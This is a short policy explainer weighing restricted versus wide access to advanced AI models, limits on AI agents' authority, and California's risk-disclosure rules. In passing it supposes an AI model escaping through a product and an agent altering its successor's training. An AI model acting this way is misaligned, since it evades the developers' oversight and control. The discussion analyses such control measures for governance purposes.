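Restricting public access protects against criminals and makes it harder for a model to escape through a product. But if only a few people can use the most capable AI, they may gain an advantage that helps them seize power themselves. Wider access would reduce that advantage and let more people look for faults, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more users. A company could compromise by giving independent investigators full access to a model before offering customers a weaker version.

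Limits on an AI's authority address the danger inside the company most directly, since they apply whether or not the company has released the model. They could stop an agent from changing its successor's training, or a military system from firing without a person's approval. But making agents wait for approval takes away some of the speed that made them valuable to the company. The limits also wouldn't bind somebody who stole the model and ran it without them.

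A developer could let few outsiders use a model while giving the model more authority than any customer would. For example, it could withhold its best model from the public and let that model run the research for the next one. Under California's law, the developer would have to give the state a confidential summary of the risks, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on the model until it released the model.
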